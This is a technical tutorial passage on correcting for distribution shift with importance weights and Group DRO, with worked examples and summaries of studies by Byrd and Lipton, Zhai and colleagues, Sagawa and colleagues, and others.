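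Under covariate shift, $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both domains, so

$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right] = \iint \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy = \iint \ell(f(x),y)\,q(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The training density $p(x)$ cancels, and the target density takes its place. Developers can't compute the integrals, but they can average over their $n$ training examples:

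$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i), \qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

For any model fixed in advance, this average is an unbiased estimate of the target loss, meaning that it may be too high or too low for one training set but is right on average over many. After developers train a model to minimise the average, it is usually too low, as ordinary training loss is.

Under label shift, $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same instead, and the same calculation gives a weight for each class:

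$$w(y)=\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose again that half of the training patches contain tumour, compared with 1% of patches in a screening programme. Tumour patches get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and healthy patches a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Of every 100 training patches with a certain suspicious look, 90 contain tumour. After weighting, these 90 count as 1.8 patches and the 10 healthy ones count as 19.8. The weighted share of tumour is 1.8/21.6, or about 8%, which is the correct figure for screening.

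Developers can make the same correction without retraining by multiplying the predicted odds of tumour (9 to 1 here) by 0.02/1.98, which again gives a probability of about 8%. This works only if the model's probabilities are accurate in the training domain.

### The cost in effective sample size

Suppose a hospital has data on 800 young and 200 old patients and wants a model for a clinic where 20% of patients are young and 80% are old. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for young patients and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for old ones. If a model misclassifies 10% of the young and 30% of the old, its plain training error is 14%. The weighted error is

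$$\frac{800\times0.25\times0.1+200\times4\times0.3}{1000}=26\%$$

which is also the error to expect at the clinic.

The estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 patients who attend the clinic, because it depends mostly on 200 people. If the losses are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$. An unweighted average over $m$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

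$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(800\times0.25+200\times4)^2}{800\times0.25^2+200\times4^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{3{,}250}\approx 308$$

The weighted average is therefore about as precise as an unweighted one over 308 patients from the clinic, and its standard error is 1.8 times what 1,000 clinic patients would give. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were old, each would have a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be about 31. A few mislabelled records among those 20 could change the result considerably.

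Developers can accept some bias in exchange for more stable weights. Kimura and Hino describe two ways to do this, each with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Flattened weights raise the ratio to a power, $w^\lambda$. Relative weights replace the denominator with a mixture of the two densities:

$$w_\lambda(x)=\frac{q(x)}{(1-\lambda)\,p(x)+\lambda\,q(x)}$$

Relative weights can't exceed $1/\lambda$, however rare an example is in training. For the hospital, the choices compare as follows.

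| Weights | Young | Old | Old patients' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Flattened, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 640 |
| Relative, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.4 | 1.6 | 50% | 640 |
| Full | 0.25 | 4 | 80% | 308 |

The two compromises agree here because the training and target shares mirror each other. With only 20 old patients, flattening would reduce their weight from 40 to 6.3, and the relative version to just under 2.

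### Coverage, a stable relation and a known target

The training data must cover every part of the target domain, because the ratio is undefined where $p(x)$ is zero. If the clinic also treats children and the hospital's data includes none, the weighted average leaves them out and the developer gets no warning.

Weighting can't correct concept shift either. If a new drug has halved the risk of a disease in old patients since the hospital collected its data, weighting gives out-of-date examples four times the influence.

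Developers also need information about the target domain. For covariate shift they need at least a sample of its unlabelled inputs, and for label shift they need its class shares or a way to estimate them. Weighting for the wrong target can make an estimate less accurate. If 80% of the clinic's patients turned out to be young, the unweighted estimate of 14% would have been right and the weighted estimate of 26% wrong. Developers who know only which groups are at risk can instead try to improve results for the worst-performing group, for example with Group DRO, which raises the weight of groups with high losses.

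### Estimating the ratio

Patients in two age groups are easy to count, but nobody can count how often each possible image occurs. A common solution is to train a classifier to tell the two domains apart. Developers pool $n_p$ training inputs with $n_q$ unlabelled target inputs and train the classifier to predict which set each one came from. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier outputs the probability

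$$c(x)=\frac{n_q\,q(x)}{n_q\,q(x)+n_p\,p(x)}$$

that input $x$ came from the target. Solving for the ratio gives

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{n_p}{n_q}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

If the developer in the hospital example adds 1,000 clinic patients to the 1,000 from the hospital, the pool contains 200 old patients from the hospital and 800 from the clinic. An old patient therefore has $c=0.8$ and a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A young patient has $c=0.2$ and a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and both weights match those obtained by counting.

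A similar formula applies when the training data are a biased sample of the target population. Kimura and Hino give the weight as $P(s=1)/P(s=1\mid x)$, where $s=1$ means that an example entered the training set. For example, if a study enrols 10% of all patients but only 2% of those over 80, each enrolled patient over 80 gets a weight of 5.

The ratio is very sensitive to errors when $c(x)$ is close to 1. With samples of equal size, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a probability of 0.99 gives 99. The domain classifier's probabilities therefore have to be accurate, and developers should compute them for examples it did not train on.

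A domain classifier that is almost always right is a bad sign for weighting, because the domains hardly overlap. Kömen and colleagues, for example, could tell lymph-node patches from two hospitals apart almost perfectly. If one of those hospitals were the target, nearly every patch from the other would get a weight close to zero, and the few patches with larger weights would dominate training.

Other methods estimate the ratio directly. Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the weighted training averages of many features equal to the target averages. Least-squares importance fitting looks for a function $\hat r$ close to the true ratio $r=q/p$. Expanding the squared error shows why this is possible without knowing either density:

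$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\hat r(x)-r(x))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_p\big[\hat r(x)^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\hat r(x)\big]+\text{constant}$$

Developers can estimate the first term from training inputs and the second from target inputs. According to Kimura and Hino, all these methods become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. One remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets and multiply the ratios between neighbours, so that a ratio of 1,000 becomes the product of three ratios of about 10. This makes the ratio easier to estimate, but the weights are just as unequal, so it doesn't raise the effective sample size.

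### Estimating class shares without target labels

Label shift needs only one weight per class. A method that Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018, black box shift estimation, finds these weights by using the mistakes of an existing classifier. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of held-out training-domain examples that belong to class $j$ and that the classifier assigns to class $i$. Let $b_i$ be the share of unlabelled target examples that it assigns to class $i$. If each class looks the same in both domains, the weights satisfy

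$$\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j=b_i$$

Suppose half of the examples in the training domain contain tumour. The classifier detects 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patches. At a new hospital it flags 18% of patches. The equations are

$$0.45\,w_{\text{tumour}}+0.05\,w_{\text{healthy}}=0.18, \qquad 0.05\,w_{\text{tumour}}+0.45\,w_{\text{healthy}}=0.82$$

The solution is 0.2 for tumour and 1.8 for healthy tissue, so 10% of the new hospital's patches contain tumour.

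The classifier doesn't need to be very accurate, but it must separate the classes to some extent. With the classifier above, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimated tumour share by 1.25 points. If the classifier flagged 55% of tumours and 45% of healthy patches, the same error would change the estimate by 10 points.

The method also relies heavily on the assumption that only the class shares differ. Suppose the new hospital's staining doubles the false alarm rate to 20%. The classifier then flags 27% of patches, and the developer, still assuming a 10% false alarm rate, estimates a tumour share of 21% when the true share is 10%.

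### When the model can fit everything

Even correct weights may have little effect on the trained model. Suppose that 5% of young patients and 25% of old patients have a disease. A model that must predict the same risk for everyone predicts 9% after unweighted training on the hospital's data and 21% after weighted training. Weighting doesn't change the predictions of a model that can fit each age group separately, which are 5% and 25% either way.

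Weights matter for the simpler model because it can't fit both groups accurately, and the weights determine where it makes its errors. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Shimodaira had already noted that weighting can have no effect when the model is correctly specified. With enough data, this is harmless under covariate shift, because unweighted training has already found the relation that holds in both domains.

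Large neural networks are a harder case because they are often overparameterised, meaning that they can fit every training example, including the noise. Training then involves no trade-off between young and old patients, but the network still makes mistakes on new patients, perhaps more often on old ones. Weighting may do little to reduce these mistakes because the weights act only through the training loss, which is close to zero for both groups.

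### Cats, dogs and weights of 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how importance weights affect such networks. They trained convolutional networks on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and for each weighting they trained nine networks with different random seeds.

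Early in training, the weights had a large effect on the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs. The effect then faded, and for most weightings the final share was indistinguishable from that of unweighted training. The same happened on images from the eight CIFAR-10 classes other than cats and dogs. Test accuracy without regularisation was between 80% and 85% for every weighting.

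Changing the weights by a factor of thousands also seemed to affect the labels of individual images no more than changing the random seed did. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weighting but different seeds. The comparison is slightly biased towards this conclusion, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds before comparing the weightings, which removes some random variation.

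One objection is that the weights *should* have no effect here, since a picture of a cat remains a cat however common dogs are. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment after giving 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label, so that a typical cat picture had a 5% chance of being labelled "dog". With dogs weighted 256 to 1, the labels "cat" and "dog" have relative weights of 0.95 and 0.05 × 256 = 12.8 for such a picture, so an ideal learner of the weighted distribution would call it a dog with 93% probability. The networks memorised the wrong labels, and the weights still had little effect on their predictions for new images.

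Byrd and Lipton also varied the network and the regularisation. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, which keeps the parameters small. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. ResNet image networks normally include batch normalisation.

| Training | Effect of the weights after long training |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no regularisation | Fades |
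| The same with dropout | Fades |
| The same with an L2 penalty | Some remains |
| ResNet with batch normalisation | Some remains |
| ResNet without batch normalisation | Fades |
| BERT, no L2 penalty | Fades |

Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the most extreme weightings, the model took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. On images, the predictions began to converge long after the networks had classified every training example correctly. The finding that the weights' effect fades therefore applies to very long training, and many developers stop while the weights still matter.

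In another test, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images from one class and weighted the loss to compensate. Removing the images clearly changed the networks' predictions, and the networks still favoured the larger class despite the weighting.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication, found that the effect of weighting also faded by about epoch 230 when networks classified cats and dogs. An L2 penalty again restored some of the effect and dropout did not, but the penalty did not help when the training classes were imbalanced. Vo also tested covariate shift by training networks to distinguish animals from vehicles and changing the mixture of cats and dogs. All the models had a validation accuracy of about 50%, even without a shift. This task is normally easy, so the experiment is probably faulty and gives no evidence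 about weighting.

### Why a large weight becomes negligible

The usual classification losses have an exponential tail. Let the margin $m$ be the model's score in favour of the correct class, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. For large margins the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight only shifts it:

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\ln 256\approx5.5$. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss further by scaling up its parameters, which increases every margin. A difference of 5.5 matters when the margins are about 10, but hardly matters when they are about 1,000.

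Consider one cat at $x=-1$, one dog at $x=1$ and the score $ax+b$, where a positive score means "dog". If the dog has a weight of 256, the loss is

$$256\,e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-(a-b)}$$

For a given slope $a$, the best $b$ is $\tfrac12\ln256\approx2.77$, which puts the boundary between the classes at $-2.77/a$. At $a=10$ the boundary is at −0.28, so the model classifies more of the space between the two animals as "dog". At $a=100$ the boundary is at −0.03, close to the midpoint, which is where it would be without weights.

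With more examples, the boundary approaches the *maximum-margin* position, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it that many times, and repeating examples doesn't move the maximum-margin boundary.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear model approaches this position with any bounded positive weights, as long as a straight boundary can separate the classes. Their bound on the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ training steps, and the weights change only the constant factor. At this rate, halving the bound reached after 1,000 steps takes a million steps. If no straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights continue to affect the solution.

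An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit, so the margins stay small enough for the example weights to affect the trained model. Dropout does not directly penalise large parameters, which is consistent with its lack of effect. Byrd and Lipton could not explain the effect of batch normalisation, because the last layer's parameters still grew large.

### A theorem about every weighting scheme

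Many methods adjust the weights as training proceeds instead of fixing them. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that changing weights can lead to the same result as fixed weights. Their first theorem concerns a linear model $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ with more parameters than training examples, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. The inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Example $i$ may have any weight $w_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$.

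According to the theorem, if the training error approaches zero, the parameters converge to a solution that depends on their starting values and the training examples, but not on how those examples are weighted. The proof has four steps.

1. Write out one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

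2. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs. The total change since the start, $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$, is therefore also a weighted sum of $x_1,\dots,x_n$, whatever the weights have been.
3. Fitting all $n$ examples exactly imposes $n$ equations, $\theta\cdot x_i=y_i$. A weighted sum of $n$ linearly independent inputs has $n$ unknown coefficients. The equations therefore have exactly one solution of this form.
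4. If the training error approaches zero, the parameters must approach that solution.

In a small example, the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have target values 1 and 0, and training starts from $\theta=(0,0,0)$. Many parameter settings fit both examples, such as (1, 0, 0), but training can reach only linear combinations of the two inputs, and the only one that fits both examples is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). The example weights affect only the path to that solution, so the prediction for a new input (0, 0, 1) is 1/3 whether the first example has a weight of 1 or 256.

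Zhai and colleagues then proved that the training error does approach zero if the learning rate is small enough and every weight settles at a positive value. Training no longer has to fit an example whose weight falls to zero. This helps explain why removing images changed Byrd and Lipton's networks but weighting the images did not.

Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks trained with the squared loss. As the width grows, the predictions of the weighted and unweighted networks become arbitrarily close. They also found that, for classification with a linear model and logistic loss, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same maximum-margin boundary.

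These results concern the end of training, but real networks have limited width and developers stop training after a limited time. The theorem shows only that weighting ends up no better than plain training, which may still do well in the target domain.

### Stopping early or using a strong penalty

The simplest response is to stop training before the weights lose their effect. Developers who do this should also weight the validation set to match the target.

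Zhai and colleagues argue that early stopping is not a general solution, because even with it, weighting methods have not significantly beaten plain training on benchmarks of real shifts. One of the two references they cite is WILDS, but most WILDS datasets include new domains, where weighting should not be expected to help much even if its effect lasted. These results are therefore weak evidence against weighting with early stopping when the target contains familiar kinds of patient in new proportions.

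An L2 penalty also has to be strong for weighting to make much difference. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a very wide network trained with a penalty still reaches a squared training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of plain training by at most a multiple of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. They illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a penalty of 0.1, the weighted and unweighted models both fitted all six images and converged to the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, they no longer fitted the images and ended at different parameters.

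For the weights to have an effect, developers therefore have to accept a worse fit to the training data. The size of the effect depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton point out that there is no obvious way to derive the right strength from the weights.

### Updating the weights during training

Images pose a further problem, because developers need good features to estimate the density ratio. They could take the features from a network trained on unweighted data, but those features suit the training domain. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, call this a circular dependency and propose to update the weights and the network together:

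1. Take a small batch of training examples and a small batch of labelled examples from the target domain.
2. Compute the current network's loss on each example.
3. Use kernel mean matching to choose weights that make the distribution of training losses resemble that of the target losses.
4. Update the network with these weights, then repeat with new batches.

Fang and colleagues trained on a version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, in which some classes were 100 or 200 times rarer than others, and tested on classes of equal size. The method received ten target examples per class. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

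| Weights | 100 times rarer | 200 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% (1.3) | 79.1% (1.2) |
| True weights | 83.3% (1.1) | 80.2% (2.1) |
| Updated during training | 84.0% (1.8) | 81.4% (1.0) |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Even the true weights made almost no difference in the first column, as expected if their effect had faded.

Updating the weights was more useful when training labels were wrong. Fang and colleagues gave 40% of the training images a random wrong label and supplied 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

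| Weight estimation | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From raw images | 80.5% | 44.3% | 10.6% |
| From the losses of a pretrained network, then fixed | 88.7% | 76.4% | 47.4% |
| From the current network's losses, updated throughout | 88.3% | 80.4% | 53.7% |

Most of the gain comes from estimating the weights with a network's losses, and updating them adds a few points on two of the three datasets. These gains don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes that training fits every example. The method gave many mislabelled images very low weights, and the network largely failed to learn their wrong labels. Changing the weights over time is therefore not enough by itself to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

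The method also needs labelled target data, which developers often lack. Fang and colleagues included this data in training, so developers who do the same need a separate test set from the target domain.

### A loss with a slower tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the exponential tail causes the fading, and that a large network can respect the weights if developers change the loss. Their polynomially tailed loss is

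$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(m)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\text{left}}(m) & \text{if } m<\beta\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{[m-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} & \text{if } m\ge\beta\end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{left}}$ is an ordinary loss, such as a scaled logistic loss, for examples with small or negative margins. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the tail is $1/m$, so doubling every margin halves every loss and keeps the weighted losses in the same proportion.

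For the cat at −1 and the dog at 1, the loss in the tail is

$$\frac{256}{a+b}+\frac{1}{a-b}$$

The best $b$ makes the dog's margin $\sqrt{256}=16$ times the cat's, which puts the boundary at −0.88 whenever the slope is large enough to put both margins in the tail. With the exponential loss, the boundary instead moved back to the middle.

Wang and colleagues proved that for linear models the final boundary depends on the weights. In a simplified setting with one class $\tau$ times larger than the other, they found that a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the smaller class, rather than the usual $\tau$, works well when $\alpha=1$. For a 10-to-1 imbalance, that weight would be about 1,000.

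The experiments tested neural networks on two tasks with balanced test sets. One was to classify hair colour in celebrity photographs, where the smallest of four training groups had only 33 images. The other was to distinguish cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training. Cross-entropy is the standard loss with an exponential tail. "Stronger weights" means the usual weights squared for hair colour and raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs.

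| Training | Hair, cross-entropy | Hair, polynomial | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end, no weights | 79.6% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| To the end, usual weights | 79.3% | 80.7% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| To the end, stronger weights | 78.7% | 82.7% | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Stopped early, usual weights | 84.9% | 84.0% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Stopped early, stronger weights | 85.1% | 85.9% | 61.2% | 63.5% |

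The weights raised accuracy with the polynomial loss and slightly lowered it with cross-entropy, as the theory suggests. But without weights, the polynomial loss was less accurate than cross-entropy. After full training, the best polynomial result was only 3.1 points above plain cross-entropy on hair colour and 2.5 points above it on cats and dogs. Further tuning raised accuracy with the polynomial loss to 67.3% on cats and dogs.

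Ordinary cross-entropy with early stopping did about as well as the untuned polynomial loss at the end of training, and better on hair colour. Developers who can stop early may therefore not need a new loss. Wang and colleagues did not report early stopping without weights, so the table doesn't show how much of that gain comes from the weights. On hair colour, discarding images from the larger groups gave an average worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, against 53.3% for the tuned polynomial loss, although the results from discarding images varied widely between runs.

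Another result suggests that the networks had not reached the limit the theory describes. Logit adjustment adds a constant for each class to the model's scores during training. Wang and colleagues say its effect should fade like that of importance weights, but it still scored 66.9% on cats and dogs after full training, 6.4 points above plain cross-entropy.

### Training that never fits all its data

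Many models never fit all their training data. In one-pass pretraining, a language model processes most documents only once, so it has little opportunity to memorise them. Even an ideal model's training loss would stay well above zero, because most passages have several plausible next words.

Such training falls outside the theorem, which requires the training error to approach zero. The model has to divide its capacity between sources, and where two sources continue the same phrase differently, its predicted probabilities depend on the sources' weights. If 90% of a phrase's examples, after weighting, continue one way and 10% another, the best prediction assigns those continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%, and changing the weights changes these probabilities. Data-mixture weights, which set how much a model trains on code, books or web pages, can therefore have a lasting effect. If developers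 later fine-tune the model for many epochs on a small dataset, it may fit every example, and the effect of the weights used in that stage can fade, as it did with BERT.

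## Weighting groups to raise the lowest group accuracy

Importance weights require a known target domain. A developer who doesn't know which patients a new clinic will treat can instead aim for a model that is accurate on every group, so that no mixture of the groups gives a poor result. This protects only against subpopulation shift, not against a hospital absent from training.

### Group DRO

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$. If the groups occur in shares $q_g$, the expected loss is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, looks for the parameters with the lowest loss under the worst possible shares:

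$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

Sagawa and colleagues solve this problem by alternating two updates. The first raises the weights of groups with high losses, and the second takes an ordinary training step with the new weights:

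$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}, \qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size $\eta$ is 1. The numerators are $0.5\,e^{0.2}\approx0.61$ and $0.5\,e^{1.2}\approx1.66$. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses are 0.3 and 0.8 at the next step, the second weight rises again, to 0.82, although the gap between the losses has narrowed. It keeps rising as long as the second group has the higher loss.

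The algorithm draws small batches and updates the weights of the groups in them. It takes less than 5% longer than plain training. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the error after $T$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, but the proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Developers need a group label for every training example, but not for the examples the model receives in use.

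### Strong regularisation

Group weights, like importance weights, have almost no effect once a network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero even on the worst training group.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and two larger datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Most blond people in it are women, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI contains 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often indicate a contradiction, and the smallest group is 1,521 pairs where the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first. The table gives the lowest accuracy on any test group.

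| Dataset and training | Long training, default settings | Strong L2 penalty | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, plain | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, plain | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, plain | 65.7% | | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI, Group DRO | 66.4% | | 77.7% |

With default settings, Group DRO raised the lowest group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds but barely helped on CelebA and MultiNLI, although Sagawa and colleagues write that it brought no improvement at all. The strong penalty was 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. It prevented the networks from fitting every image, so they could fit some groups well only at the expense of others. With this penalty, plain training correctly classified only 35.7% of the training images in the worst Waterbirds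 group, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

The largest gaps in the table exaggerate the benefit, because strong regularisation makes plain training worse. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tuned each method separately, and added a method with fixed weights that give every group equal influence.

| Dataset | Plain training | Fixed group weights | Group DRO |
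|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points over plain training and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Training with fixed weights also produced most of the gain on the two image datasets.

Some of the Waterbirds gain comes from an adjustment for group size. Small groups lose more accuracy between training and test data. With the strong penalty, the loss was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore minimised

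$$\max_g\left[L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a setting. With $C=2$, the added term is 0.27 for 56 images and 0.03 for 3,498, so training has to reach a lower loss on the smaller group. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

Fixed weights can't always replace Group DRO, even if developers choose them perfectly. Suppose training can produce only three models. Model A has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, B has losses of 1 and 0, and C has a loss of 0.6 on both, so C has the lowest worst-group loss. With weights of $w$ and $1-w$, A's weighted loss is $1-w$, B's is $w$, and C's is 0.6. Either A's or B's is always 0.5 or less, so no weights make C the best choice. This example simplifies a counterexample by Sagawa and colleagues. They also proved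 that suitable weights exist for convex losses, but finding them requires solving the Group DRO problem.

### Larger models and smaller datasets

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained ResNet-10 image networks of different widths on CelebA, weighting the images so that each group had equal influence. As the networks grew, average error fell but error on the worst group rose. They also trained large networks on a balanced subset, made by randomly discarding images until every group was the same size as the smallest.

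| Network | Training images | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | All, weighted | 25.6% |
| Large enough to fit every image | All, weighted | over 60% |
| Large enough to fit every image | Balanced subset, 3.4% of the total | 15.1% |

Discarding more than 96% of the images gave the best result. Average error was 11.1%, compared with 11.3% for the narrowest network. With balanced subsets, larger networks had lower average error and lower worst-group error.

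The proposed explanation is that large networks tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 images with an unusual background. If the bird is unclear in 10% of images, a network that relies on the bird has to memorise about 480, so relying on the background requires less memorisation. In a balanced subset of 56 images per group, relying on the background means memorising 112 images, while relying on the bird means memorising only about 22. Weighting keeps the full training set, so it doesn't change how many images the network has to memorise for either solution.

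Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues made this precise for a linear model with one reliable feature, one spurious feature and many noise features of total variance $\sigma^2$. Among all models that fit the training data with a given margin, training favours the one with the smallest parameters. Memorising an example requires large parameters on its noise. If the spurious feature is precise enough, and $n_{\text{min}}$ of the $n$ examples go against it, then

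$$\lVert\theta_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert\theta_{\text{reliable}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

for some constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$. The first bound grows only with the number of exceptions and the second with the whole dataset, so the spurious solution wins when exceptions are rare.

The resulting theorem covers an extreme case. If at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Large models also did worse in simulations with milder data. With 10% exceptions, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for large models. The harm from size disappeared when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the spurious feature with noise.

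### Simple balancing compared with Group DRO

If discarding data works so well, developers may not need Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on four datasets. The fourth, CivilComments, tests whether a model can recognise toxic online comments, and its groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The weighting methods draw examples with unequal probabilities, so that each class or group appears equally often on average. The subsampling methods discard examples once, before training.

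Idrissi and colleagues tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and penalty, and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, in per cent. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassifies.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
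|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Weighting classes | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling classes | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Weighting groups | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
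| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Subsampling groups averaged only 1.7 points less than Group DRO and beat it on two of the four datasets. Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 8.4 points more than any other method. Only 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn much more than this shortcut. Balancing the six groups by subsampling would leave 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing this much data outweighs the benefit of removing a weak correlation, whereas Group DRO can correct the correlation more gently.

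Subsampling classes did worst, probably because it can discard examples from rare groups. On Waterbirds it cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds shown on water.

Plain training scored 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA here, much higher than the 63.7% and 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' earlier experiments. Group DRO's advantage therefore shrinks from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 points to 7 on CelebA. Both teams chose models by worst-group validation accuracy, so the wider search over settings is a likely reason for the difference. When a paper reports a large gain over plain training, part of that gain may come from tuning plain training too little.

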